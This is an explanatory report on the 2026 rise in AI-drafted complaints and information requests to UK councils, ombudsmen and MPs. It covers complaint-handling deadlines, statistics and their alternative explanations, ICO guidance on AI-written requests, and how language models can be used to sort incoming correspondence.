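# AI-written complaints and AI-assisted replies in UK public bodies, 2026

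## What was reported in November 2026, and how a complaint is normally handled

An AI-assisted complaint is one that a chatbot has drafted in whole or in part. The sender describes a grievance in a few words, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT turns the description into a formal letter, sometimes with legal arguments. During 2026, councils, MPs' offices and other public bodies in the UK reported that they were receiving more of these letters and that staff needed longer to answer them. Some of these bodies have begun to use AI to help handle complaints, or are considering it.

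### The press reports

The subject became widely known on 8 November 2026, when the Guardian published a report on what several outlets then called the "AI clog". Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a short Russian news item named after the British paper, appeared the same day. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* and the Chinese news portal ifeng's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) ("AI complaints overwhelm UK public bodies") followed on 9 November. On 10 November, il Giornale published *In Gran Bretagna i cittadini combattono la burocrazia con l’AI* (2026), a satirical column on the story by the Italian writer Massimiliano Parente. All four retell the Guardian's report, so their agreement on a figure does not independently confirm it.

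The most widely repeated figure is about the length of complaints. Parente wrote in il Giornale that complaints which used to fill two pages now fill as many as twenty, and that someone had reported one of 200 pages. According to ifeng, most complaints have grown to ten times their former length, which is a much larger claim. Both outlets attribute the tenfold increase to Lawyers in Local Government, a professional association for council lawyers, but neither mentions anyone measuring a sample of letters. The safest reading is that council lawyers now see very long complaints often enough to remark on them.

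Some letters cite court rulings from abroad, including Canadian ones, and some cite rulings that do not exist. These invented rulings are hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Parente's joke about them has a serious point, which is that the chatbot saves the sender time but leaves an official to search for a ruling it made up. Even when the ruling turns out to be false, the official can't discard the letter because, as ifeng noted, staff still have to judge whether there is a real grievance behind it.

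The third widely repeated figure comes from a senior caseworker in one MP's office, who estimated that chatbots now play some part in about half of the emails the office receives. Kommersant quoted the caseworker as describing a trickle in 2024 and an avalanche now. The estimate is one person's impression, and none of the accounts explains how the caseworker identifies AI-assisted emails. "Some part" could mean anything from corrected spelling to a letter the sender never read.

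Kommersant also reported that researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research organisation GovAI call the wider pattern "agentic flooding", meaning a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI, that strains a government service. The strain arises because a person can now produce a letter in seconds or minutes, while reading, checking and answering it takes about as long per page as before. Deborah Evans, the chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, told the Guardian that similar problems were appearing in every sector. According to Kommersant, she also praised AI as a quick and useful tool that lets people write highly professional-sounding complaints. This helps people who struggle with official English.

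Local reporting from the same autumn gives some support independent of the Guardian. Wallace (2026), in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, reported on 6 October that the Welsh county had updated its complaints policy because of AI-generated complaints. Later that month Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, described an annual report in which Rhondda Cynon Taf Council noted more "likely" use of AI in complaints about adult and children's services. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported that Newport's council faced what it called a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*, reported more and longer cases at Lewisham council in south-east London, a few with stray references to "Federal Criminals", a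 term from American law. These observations still come from the organisations that have to answer the complaints, but they come from different places, and most predate the November coverage or concern a council it did not feature.

### Whether public bodies already reply with AI

Il Giornale ran Parente's column under a headline saying that British citizens are fighting the bureaucracy with AI, and that the bureaucracy now replies with AI ("Che ora risponde con l'AI"). The headline presents the AI replies as fact, but Parente wrote only that public offices "stanno pensando" (are thinking) of having AI summarise the complaints and perhaps write the answers.

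The column's genre also makes it a poor guide to what any British office does. Parente compares the 200-page complaint to a volume of Proust, digresses about a stolen wallet, and ends by proposing that the authorities abolish the fine and leave the two AIs to argue while everyone parks where they like. The column is still a fair guide to how the story looked from abroad.

Wiltshire Council, a local authority in south-west England, has the most specific plan in the coverage. According to ifeng, it is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies. The council's own statements confirm the general direction. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026), published some weeks earlier on the trade news site LocalGov, summarised the council's annual complaints report. The council said it was exploring AI tools for complaints and that AI was helping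 with administration, so that officers could concentrate on investigation and resolution. It promised guidance on responsible use during 2026-27, with human judgement remaining central.

Two days later, Eichler (2026) wrote in *Wiltshire Council on rising complaints and the use of AI* that the council "is itself using AI in complaint handling". The article introduced a video interview with Perry Holmes, the council's director for legal and governance. "Administration" could cover anything from logging a complaint to work much closer to the reply. Wiltshire therefore counts as already using AI for some of the work around complaints. The evidence shows only that the council is considering AI for summaries and first drafts, the two uses that made the news.

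### The ordinary path of a complaint

Public bodies handle a twenty-page complaint letter under a procedure with fixed deadlines. The procedure varies across the UK's public bodies, but the standard for English councils is the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*. The Ombudsman is an independent body that reviews complaints about councils and social care providers in England after the council or provider has given its final answer. The Code does not apply to the Welsh councils in the autumn reports.

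The Ombudsman issued the Code as "advice and guidance" under the Local Government Act 1974. Councils should consider it when writing their procedures and answering complaints, and the Ombudsman expects a good reason from any council that decides not to follow it. *News from the Ombudsman* (2025), a newsletter from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, announced that the Ombudsman would start applying the Code in its own casework from April 2026. Some councils changed their timetables to match. Staffordshire County Council promised shorter response times from 1 April 2026, in line with the Code, in its notice *Upcoming changes to our Corporate Complaints Process*. Many English councils were therefore adjusting to tighter deadlines in the same year that they reported longer letters.

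Social landlords have a code of their own, the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* (2024). The two ombudsmen aligned their codes on purpose, as Eichler (2026) reported in a question-and-answer article in May, so that a council with housing can run one complaints policy for tenants and other residents alike. The time limits in the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's Code are these:

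| Step | What the council does | Time limit | Longest extension without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Logs the complaint at stage 1 and confirms receipt | 5 working days from receipt | None stated |
| Stage 1 | Investigates and sends a full first reply | 10 working days from acknowledgement | 10 working days |
| Acknowledgement of a request for review | Logs the request at stage 2 and sets out the issues still open | 5 working days from the request | None stated |
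| Stage 2 | Reviews the case and sends the final reply | 20 working days from acknowledgement | 20 working days |

The standard limits give a council a total of 40 working days, or eight weeks, from the first letter to the final answer, not counting the time the resident takes between stages. If the council uses both extensions in full, the total is 70 working days.

When a message arrives, the council first decides whether it is a complaint or a service request, in which a resident wants something done, such as having a missed bin collected. The distinction matters for workloads. In 2025-26, Wiltshire's complaints team handled 2,384 service requests and 783 formal complaints, according to Eichler. The council also considers which complaints it can settle early and which need a closer look, taking into account how complex the matter is and whether the person is vulnerable or at risk.

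The complaint then goes to a case officer, the employee who investigates it and prepares the reply. The case officer works out what the person is unhappy about, finds the records, asks the service concerned for its account, and compares what happened with what should have happened. The reply must address every point raised and give clear reasons, citing relevant policy, law and good practice where appropriate. It must also make clear which matters the council is responsible for and which it is not. The case officer sends the reply once the answer is known, even if a repair or refund is still to come.

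Of the Code's requirements, the duty to address all points best explains why long complaints are a burden. A resident writing alone might raise three points in two pages. If a chatbot expands the same grievance into thirty points, a case officer who follows the Code closely must address all thirty within the same ten-day limit, including those that rest on a misreading of the law. A council may extend the deadline for a complex case if it explains why and gives the person the ombudsman's details, but this only postpones the work. Residents may also add to a complaint during stage 1, and the council should include related new points in its reply if it has not yet sent it and doing so would not delay it unreasonably.

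A resident who remains dissatisfied can ask for stage 2, the internal review, without giving reasons. The council should make reasonable efforts to find out what is still wrong, state in its acknowledgement what it understands the open issues to be, and ask if anything is unclear. One sentence is enough to escalate a complaint, so escalation was already easy before chatbots. A chatbot can change the content of the request, which may now be a long rebuttal of the first reply. Stage 2 must be considered by someone who did not consider stage 1, so a second employee has to read the file from the beginning. The final reply sets out in plain language how the council understood the complaint, what it decided and why, what remedy it offers, what remains to be done and how to reach the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman advises against a third stage because it would make the process too long, and against a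 single stage because it may leave the council unable to check its own answer.

The Code covers only complaints with no procedure set by law, which excludes some complaints about children's services, adult social care and public health. It also does not apply to complaints about councillors' conduct. The law allows only one stage for adult social care complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman wrote in *Complaint Handling Guides Launched* that a number of councils had been unaware of this legislation and that some were still running two stages.

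The ombudsman is the last stage. It investigates what the law calls maladministration and service failure, which the Ombudsman itself calls "fault". Most cases that reach it get only an initial check. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Wiltshire Council* page shows that it dealt with 103 complaints about the council in the year to March 2026. It set aside 31 as outside its remit or not yet ready, including some from people who had not first given the council a chance to respond. It assessed and closed another 49, and investigated 23. The council recorded 783 formal complaints in the same year, which suggests that most people who complain get no further reply after the council's own, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same cases.

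### Complaints and other correspondence

Much of the November coverage used "complaint" for almost any letter of protest. Parente's main example is a person contesting a fine. Ifeng listed social care, refuse collection, parking penalties and planning applications together. Public bodies handle these matters under different rules and often in different teams, so a count of one kind of letter is not evidence about another.

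A freedom of information (FOI) request asks for recorded information. The person asking needs no grievance and does not have to give a reason. The public body normally has 20 working days to answer, and disputes go to the Information Commissioner, the regulator for information rights, instead of the local government ombudsman. In *Wiltshire Council (25 016 431)*, decided in December 2025, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman declined to investigate a complaint from a woman it called Mrs Y, who said the council had accused her of rudeness to a councillor and would not share its evidence. The Ombudsman said the Information Commissioner was better placed to deal with access to information, though Mrs Y presumably saw the whole matter as one dispute with the council. The record 4,769 requests that Transport for London received in 2025-26, a figure ifeng repeated in its article on complaints,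 were also FOI requests.

An appeal against a fine is a legal challenge to a particular penalty. A motorist in England who disputes a council parking ticket first asks the council to cancel it. If the council refuses, the motorist can appeal to an independent tribunal. The dispute is about whether the penalty was valid, so an apology for poor service would not settle it. Legal citations are more relevant here than in a complaint about missed bins, and an invented one may do more damage to the sender's case.

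Planning objections differ again because they concern a decision the council has not yet made, usually on someone else's application. Officers weigh the planning arguments in an objection alongside the council's policies, but they do not investigate the objector's grievance or owe the objector a two-stage reply. A resident who believes the council mishandled the application can complain about that separately.

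An MP who receives a complaint did not make the disputed decision and usually cannot reverse it. The MP's caseworkers read the letter, decide whether to take it up and, if they do, write to the council or department concerned, so one complaint can create work in two offices. The caseworker's estimate of half, even if accurate, applies only to an MP's inbox, and the share at councils may be higher or lower.

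A single letter can fall into several of these categories. A driver might dispute a parking penalty, complain about the manner of the warden who issued it, and demand the warden's training records. The dispute belongs to the penalty process, the complaint about the warden is a stage 1 complaint, and the demand for records is an FOI request with its own deadline. If the driver asks a chatbot for the strongest possible letter, all three can easily end up spread over twenty pages, and an officer has to find and separate them before the right teams can start work.

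## Finding out how much of the increase is due to AI

To find out how much of its extra work comes from AI, a public body needs to know how many of its letters a chatbot helped to write and how many of those it would have received anyway. Suppose a council received 100 complaints last year and 120 this year, and a chatbot helped with 40 of the 120. AI accounts for the whole increase if half of those 40 people would not have complained without the chatbot, but for none of it if all 40 would have complained anyway. Counting AI-assisted letters is difficult, and even an accurate count would not show how many people would have written without AI.

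Public bodies also have little reason to record who used a chatbot, because this rarely changes how they must treat the letter. According to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance for public bodies from the Information Commissioner's Office, using AI to write an FOI request is like using any other technology. The body must answer unless the request fails the ordinary legal conditions.

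### More requests and longer requests

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, who coined the term "agentic flooding", distinguishes two kinds of surge. Quantitative flooding is an increase in the number of requests a service receives, and qualitative flooding is an increase in the complexity of each request, for example because the average letter gets longer.

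A complaints team's log shows a rise in the number of complaints but not in their length, because a two-page complaint and a twenty-page complaint each count as one case. In the November coverage, council lawyers described longer letters, while the GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads at some MPs' offices had at least doubled, as ifeng reported.

To measure length, a council would have to compare old complaints about one subject, such as missed bins, with new ones. It could take a sample from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another from this year, and count the separate points in each. Points are a better measure than pages because, under their code, English councils should reply to every point. Researchers have done something similar with court papers, which are often public. Schmitz and colleagues cite work by Shah and Levy, who found that cases brought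 without a lawyer have grown sharply since 2022, in average length and as a share of all cases in the US federal courts.

A council could also compare written complaints with those it takes by telephone. If chatbots are causing the increase, written complaints should grow faster than telephone ones, although some of that growth may come from people who would previously have phoned.

### Recognising AI-written text

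Most estimates of AI use rest on the judgement of the staff who read the letters. Lewis reported that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council wrote only of "likely" use. Ben Worthy, who studies freedom of information at Birkbeck, University of London, surveyed council FOI offices in January 2025 and January 2026 about requests that AI had helped with in some way. Staff estimated the share at 5% in the first survey and 11% in the second. He told MPs in May that these figures were "very rough", according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

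Worthy also pointed out that "using AI" has no settled meaning. It can even cover a request that a person made only because a chatbot suggested it. The estimate of about half from the MP's caseworker has the same problem, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

FOI staff have told the ICO that AI-assisted requests can be very long and repetitive, with unrelated comments that make it harder to see what information the person wants. But people wrote like that before chatbots existed. An angry resident can repeat one point for ten pages, and a resident who copies a campaign group's template may sound as formal as ChatGPT.

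Mistakes of this kind distort the count most when AI-assisted letters are a minority. If 110 of 1,000 letters are AI-assisted, in line with Worthy's 11%, an officer who recognises 80% of those and wrongly suspects 10% of the rest would flag 88 AI-assisted letters and 89 ordinary ones. Half of the officer's suspicions would be wrong, and the council would report an AI share of nearly 18%.

Officers can also fail to recognise requests that AI wrote. Martin Rosenbaum, a former BBC journalist who wrote a handbook on FOI requests, finds AI-written requests wordy but says their quality has improved (Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*). Some officers in Worthy's survey said AI had made certain requests better and more to the point. An officer who expects chatbots to ramble will probably not notice that one wrote a short, accurate request.

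Some clues are much firmer, such as a citation of a ruling that does not exist or the American legal terms that turned up in Lewisham. But they identify only careless senders, and even then someone has to infer that AI was used. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum describes a case in which the ICO concluded from false statements in a request for an internal review that the sender had relied on AI. The same article cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Rosenbaum knew of no similar research in the UK.

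### The agentic flooding study

Schmitz and colleagues collected judgements of this sort for government services in 12 countries, including the UK, covering the same 13 areas in each, from benefits and courts to FOI. For each area in each country, a language model with web search listed services where AI might be causing a surge, which produced 2,288 candidates in total. The first author removed a few by hand, and a model then researched each of the others while another model acted as a sceptical reviewer. The first author checked the results before accepting or rejecting each case.

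A case had to meet three criteria:

- There had to be a plausible and specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use, such as drafting a complaint that a person can then submit online.
- Official statements or another good source had to show a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source such as an established news outlet, had to attribute the change to AI.

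Only 84 candidates, fewer than one in twenty, met all three criteria. They came from 11 jurisdictions. The third criterion, that somebody had publicly blamed AI, ruled out the most candidates. The remaining services may also have been affected, since many officials may have noticed a change and never commented on it. The study also does not estimate how common flooding is, because the researchers set out to find positive cases.

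Government officials said AI was involved in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources said so in the other 26. The researchers recorded greater complexity in 76 cases (90%) and greater volume in 50 (60%), with both in 42. In 87% of cases, the increase came from cheap, legally sophisticated text. People still handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no sign yet of AI agents using government websites on their own.

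The gap between 90% and 60% may be partly because officials cannot always tell when AI has been used. An officer who reads a free-text letter can suspect that a chatbot wrote it, but an online form with short fields looks the same whether a person or a chatbot filled it in. The researchers acknowledge that AI could therefore be increasing the number of form submissions without anyone attributing the rise to it.

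Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake independently. The range of countries and services gives this argument some weight, but officials read the same news and talk to colleagues in similar jobs, so their judgements are less independent than the number of cases implies. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, so they do not rely on this argument to measure AI's effect. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases they plot began before ChatGPT's release. They also accept that their checks may have missed errors by the language models.

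Two of the paper's ten illustrative cases are British. One is Money Claims Online and the newer Online Civil Money Claims, which people in England and Wales use to sue for money they are owed. The other is public consultation on English councils' local plans, which set out where building may take place. The researchers recorded an increase in the number and complexity of submissions in both cases. Both accept free text, as complaints procedures do, although neither is a complaints procedure.

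Civil money claims are among the more serious cases in the study. Claimants can win money, and before chatbots the difficulty of writing a claim deterred many people. An ordinary complaint to a council seldom brings much money, so people should have less incentive to make one, but the council still has to investigate and reply.

### Requests, complaints and appeals in the UK

The available UK figures all count cases, not pages, so they show changes in volume but not in length. The most regular official series covers FOI requests to central government. Markson (2026) reported in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* that the bodies the Cabinet Office monitors received more requests in 2025 than in any other year since monitoring began in 2005. Scottish public bodies also had a record year, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's September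 2026 news release, *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals*. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* gives the latest figures for complaints about English authorities.

| What the figure counts | Year before | Latest year | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOI requests to Transport for London | Not given | 4,769 (2025-26) | 5% above the previous peak | ifeng |
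| FOI requests to Scottish public bodies | 98,605 | 111,241 (2025-26) | +13% | Scottish Information Commissioner |
| FOI requests to all monitored central government bodies | 83,041 | 94,526 (2025) | +14% | Markson |
| FOI requests to government departments alone | 38,536 | 46,545 (2025) | +21% | Rosenbaum |
| Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | Not given | 27,625 (2025-26) | +33% | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman |
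| FOI complaints to the ICO | 7,639 | 10,713 (2025-26) | +40% | House of Commons Procedure Committee |
| FOI appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner | 593 | 1,084 (2025-26) | +83% | Scottish Information Commissioner |

A transfer of old military records makes the total for central government a poor guide to the effect of AI. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence began moving about 9.7 million service personnel files to The National Archives. Rosenbaum explains that the ministry had treated applications for these files as routine business, but the archive counts them as FOI requests. According to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), its bulletin for January to March, the transfer led to a 321% rise in the archive's requests between 2022 and 2025.

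A fall in requests to The National Archives can also lower the total. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025) reported a record 23,547 requests for April to June 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 20,592, 10% fewer than a year earlier. Requests to The National Archives fell by 2,555 over the same period, more than the overall drop of 2,343.

Rosenbaum therefore looks at departments alone, where requests rose by 21% in 2025, and thinks AI was probably one of the causes. But according to the newer bulletin, departments received only 239 more requests in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of about 2%. People are unlikely to have stopped using chatbots that winter, so either AI contributed less to the 2025 increase than the timing suggests, or its effect on new requests to departments had levelled off, at least for one quarter.

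Appeals have grown much faster than first requests. In Scotland they rose from 0.6% of requests to almost 1%. At the old rate, the growth in requests would have led to about 76 more appeals to the Commissioner, but there were 491 more. Most of the rise therefore came from people being more willing to challenge an answer. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for FOI and transparency, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that AI is probably giving people more confidence to continue. Someone who might once have been put off by an internal review can now ask a chatbot how to proceed and get a couple of legalistic pages to send.

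The Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, said that in one three-month period his office found that 34% of its appeals were machine generated. The news release does not explain how staff identified these appeals. Hamilton also said that some people were using AI to make several appeals each, so the share of appellants who used AI could be well below 34%.

As a rough test, if 34% of appeals had been machine generated all year, that would be about 370 of the 1,084. If none of those people would have appealed without AI, they would account for three quarters of the increase. The rest would be due to something else, or to AI-assisted appeals that the office did not recognise.

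Ombudsmen's caseloads have risen too. Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by a third in 2025-26, but they were already growing by about 15% a year, according to its *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. The report's total of 22,010 for 2024-25 includes enquiries and is not the base for the 33% rise.

Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures for the past three years from twelve complaints bodies, including this ombudsman and the Housing Ombudsman. The figures fluctuated a lot, but the broad trend was upward at all twelve. None of the bodies appeared to have formally analysed AI's part in the increase. Rosenbaum called the evidence that AI contributed "circumstantial and anecdotal", but added that it would be surprising if it had no effect. The charts also show that an administrative event can easily look like a change in demand. The Pensions Ombudsman's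 caseload dipped and then jumped in mid-2023 because its online form was temporarily out of action.

### Explanations other than AI

A poll for the ICO offers the most direct evidence that chatbots create requests that would not otherwise exist. Seddon told MPs on 20 May 2026 that around 12% of people said they had made an FOI request because a generative AI tool prompted them to while they were researching something. Seddon had seen the results only just before the hearing, and did not say how many people took part or whether the 12% referred to everyone polled or only to those who had made a request. The latter seems more likely, because Seddon listed other reasons people gave for making requests in the same research, including an issue that mattered to them (29%).

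If 12% of a year's requests existed only because of such prompts, the total would be about 14% higher than without them. This is close to the growth in several UK figures. However, the poll counted people, not requests, and some of them might have thought of making a request anyway. The estimate also leaves out anyone who had already decided to make a request and used a chatbot only to write it.

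Seddon relied on timing to argue that AI caused the wider increase. FOI complaints to the ICO had historically grown by 20% to 25% every five years. In 2025-26 they were up by 16% in the first quarter, 38% in the second and 60% in each of the last two. Other organisations saw sharp increases at the same time, and these increases followed the release of many new AI tools. "That really has to be the reason why," Seddon told the MPs, while admitting that there was no hard evidence. The civic charity mySociety, which runs a website for making FOI requests, wrote in *New ICO guidance* that it was still unclear whether AI was the direct cause.

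News events explain part of the Scottish increase. Hamilton said two well-publicised cases had encouraged people to make requests, one about NHS Fife's handling of an employment tribunal and the other about the Scottish Government's openness over the investigation into the former First Minister Nicola Sturgeon. These cases are unlikely to explain the 40% rise in complaints to the ICO in the same year, because the ICO does not regulate FOI in Scotland.

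Greater awareness of the law can also explain only part of the increase. The share of people in Scotland who had heard of the FOI Act rose from 88% in 2024 to 93%, so the number who had heard of it grew by about 6%. If requests had grown in proportion, awareness would account for a little under half of the 13% rise in requests, but very little of the 83% rise in appeals. However, having heard of a law is a weak measure of knowing how to use it.

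Worsening services are a more serious alternative explanation. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, called the new figures "concerning" and used them to argue for reform of local services, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*. The increase covered every service area, which could result from a general decline in council services or from a tool that helps people complain about anything. For worsening services to explain the whole increase, they would have had to deteriorate about twice as fast in 2025-26 as in the two years before.

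Poor service and AI can also reinforce each other. In the first quarter of 2026, government departments answered 88% of FOI requests on time, down from 91% a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office. If long AI-assisted letters contribute to the delays, some complaints about lateness are an indirect effect of AI, even when the complainant has never used a chatbot.

Changes in ombudsmen's powers explain little of the council figures. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman began applying its new code to its own casework only after the year in which complaints rose by a third. The changes it had requested to the law on what it can investigate were still proposals in its 2024-25 report.

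Housing is different because the law has changed. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman, a redress scheme for the property sector and not a public body, rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the rise to housing reform, consumer awareness and AI together, but nobody has separated their effects.

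Three explanations could apply to all these organisations at once: AI, a general decline in services, and a greater willingness to complain, which Rosenbaum also mentions. The speed of the change is evidence for AI. But people may be more willing to complain because a chatbot tells them what to do next, so even with a careful survey it would be hard to work out how much of the increase is due to each.

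### Whether the extra complaints have merit

A rise in complaints is less of a problem if the complaints are justified. The usual measure of whether they are is the uphold rate, the share of decided cases in which the reviewer agrees at least partly with the person who complained. The Scottish Information Commissioner found wholly or partly for the requester in 77% of formal decisions in 2025-26. Seddon put the ICO's rate at around 55%. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 83% of the complaints it investigated in detail in 2024-25.

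These rates are high partly because weak cases drop out before anyone decides them. The Scottish Commissioner closed 891 appeals during the year but made a formal decision in only 301. An even smaller share of cases gets through the early checks at the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO), which reviews complaints about Scottish public bodies. The SPSO's *2025-26 Complaints statistics* reports 6,075 closed complaints, of which only 163 reached the investigation stage, and an uphold rate of 81%. If chatbots had added a thousand hopeless complaints, the early checks would have removed most of them and the uphold rate would barely have changed.

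The number of investigations by the English ombudsman is weak evidence about the merit of the extra complaints. Complaints rose by a third while investigations fell from 4,441 to 4,335, but the Ombudsman did not decide more cases overall. According to Local Government Lawyer, it decided 22,006 complaints in 2025-26, compared with 22,010 complaints and enquiries dealt with the year before, and it investigated about a fifth in both years. As far as the two counts are comparable, the Ombudsman handled the same amount of work as before, while about 5,600 more complaints arrived than it decided. Many of the additional cases may still have been waiting.

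Trends in central government give a better indication. Rosenbaum notes that the share of internal reviews which overturn a refusal to release information, wholly or in part, has risen again, to 28%. A large increase in baseless challenges should have lowered that share. Rosenbaum's explanation is that FOI officers refuse too often because they fear blame for releasing information more than for withholding it. If so, a chatbot that persuades people to ask for a review may be helping to correct mistakes.

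Outright abuse also seems rare. In the first quarter of 2026, the bodies in the Cabinet Office statistics refused 208 requests as vexatious or repeated, about 1% of the total. They had to ask for clarification of 2,010, nearly a tenth. This fits the complaint that many requests are unclear, but the bulletin does not show which requests involved AI.

None of this shows whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more or less often than those people write alone. Schmitz and colleagues mention one relevant case, the German social courts, where people now challenge benefit decisions more readily but there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. In the UK, the Scottish Commissioner's office has already sorted three months of appeals into machine-generated ones and others, and could compare how often each group wins.

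## Receiving and sorting complaints

Before a case officer can investigate a complaint, someone has to work out what kind of message it is, whether it is valid, what the person wants, how urgent it is and which team should deal with it. This sorting, or triage, takes little effort for a two-paragraph complaint about a missed bin collection, but much more when a sign that somebody is in danger appears deep in a twenty-page letter.

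### What the message is and whether it is valid

The ICO has published guidance on AI-written FOI requests and on AI-written subject access requests, in which a person asks an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The FOI guidance first appeared on 6 May 2026, according to *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests* by the solicitor Amanda Leiu, and the current page is dated 22 October. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) followed on 11 November.

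Using AI does not by itself make an FOI request or a subject access request invalid. An FOI request must be in writing, give the person's real name and a contact address, and describe the information wanted. A request that meets these conditions is valid even if it misstates the law or cites a nonexistent ICO decision. The ICO refers public bodies to the same conditions if they suspect that someone is using AI to send requests under false names, or that a bot is sending them with no person involved. For subject access requests, the ICO compares AI to a spell checker, and the test is whether the person is clearly asking for their own information.

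Subject access requests carry an extra risk because the reply contains personal data. If a chatbot has invented the contact address, the organisation could send someone's records to a stranger. The ICO expects staff to check the address against their own records and to confirm it if they are unsure. It also warns that fraudsters may use AI to forge identity documents or letters of authority, in which case staff should contact the person concerned directly.

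The same principle on validity applies to complaints. Under the English councils' code, an expression of dissatisfaction can be a complaint however the person makes it. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), Paula Sussex, reviews complaints about the NHS in England and UK government departments. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026) records her telling MPs in March that her office had to receive AI-written complaints like any others. The address check is also worth using for complaints when the reply will discuss someone's care or finances.

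### What the person wants

Long AI-written requests often ask for more than the sender needs. The ICO advises FOI staff to contact the sender promptly if the scope is unclear. It says staff may tell the sender that AI seems to have complicated the request, and may politely correct mistakes about the law. If answering would exceed the legal cost limit, staff must help the sender narrow the request. The ICO also offers website wording that public bodies can use to ask people to check AI drafts for accuracy, tone and length, and to request only what they want.

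All of this except the cost limit would work for complaints. A case officer can write, "The ruling you mention does not seem to exist, but we will look into the missed visits." But asking for clarification is riskier, because a council has ten working days from its acknowledgement to send a first reply. If the resident takes a week to explain, the officer usually has a week less to investigate.

The grounds for refusal carry over least. A public body may consider refusing an FOI request if it would be excessively burdensome, if the person keeps asking for much the same information, or if the only aim is to disrupt. It may also consider refusing if someone pursues a matter the body has already closed, or if a group uses AI to send many related requests as a campaign. For subject access requests, the test is whether the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", which the law firm Slaughter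 and May describes as a slightly higher threshold.

Neither test applies to complaints. A council can decline to reopen a complaint that has been through both stages, and it can limit contact with a persistent complainant under its own policy on unreasonable behaviour. But length alone is no reason to reject a first complaint. Rejections at this point mostly concern the complaint's subject. Sussex told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that staff quickly spot complaints that belong with another ombudsman. The law also bars the PHSO from taking most complaints more than 12 months old.

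Three solicitors at Sharpe Pritchard add in Local Government Lawyer that AI-written complaints do not change public bodies' legal duties. A body that publishes a complaints procedure has to follow it, and residents could challenge a decision if the body used AI on some complaints but not others without a good reason.

### How a model sorts messages

Public bodies were automating some of this work before ChatGPT. In 2018 the Department for Transport, which received 70,000 pieces of correspondence a year, built a prototype that picked the team for parliamentary questions with 90% accuracy (PublicTechnology, *Department for Transport develops AI tool for handling correspondence*, 2018). According to Slaughter and May, the ICO accepts the use of AI to triage inboxes of information requests, provided the body complies with data protection law.

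To sort mail with a language model, a public body first writes a list of categories, such as complaint, service request, FOI request and appeal, and describes each one. Software then sends the model each incoming message with the list and an instruction to choose a category. The model returns a label in a fixed format, and the case management system uses the label to put the message in a queue. The body can also instruct the model to return the sender's name, the topic or whether anyone seems to be at risk.

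Many sorting systems also produce a confidence score for each category. Suppose a message scores 55% for "complaint" and 40% for "service request". If the body has set a threshold of 80%, neither score is high enough, so the message goes to a member of staff. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes by the machine but more messages for staff to sort.

The ICO's *Registration Inbox AI* (2022) describes a simple automated system for answering emails, in use since May 2021. It handles about 23,000 emails a month from organisations that pay the regulator's data protection fee. If the software rates an email as at least 80% likely to be about a change of address, it replies with a link to the right form. Other senders get a standard acknowledgement. The ICO could leave this step entirely to software because the worst likely result was an irrelevant link.

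A score of 80% is useful only if the software is right about 80% of the time when it gives that score. This is harder to establish with chatbot-style models, which can return a label with no score. If the instruction asks for a score, the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text. The only reliable check is to compare the model's labels with those of experienced staff on a large set of real messages.

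The ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation* describes a language model that reads complaints emailed to the ICO and fills in the fields of a new case. If required details are missing or in the wrong form, the email goes to a queue for staff. A wrong name in the right field would pass this check, so case officers also have to compare each new case with the original email.

### How many urgent cases a tool misses

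Suppose a council receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them urgent. A tool that finds 90% of urgent messages would flag 18 and miss two. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980, it would add 49 false alarms. Staff would have 67 messages to read first, about a quarter of them urgent, and the two missed cases would be among the 933 treated as routine.

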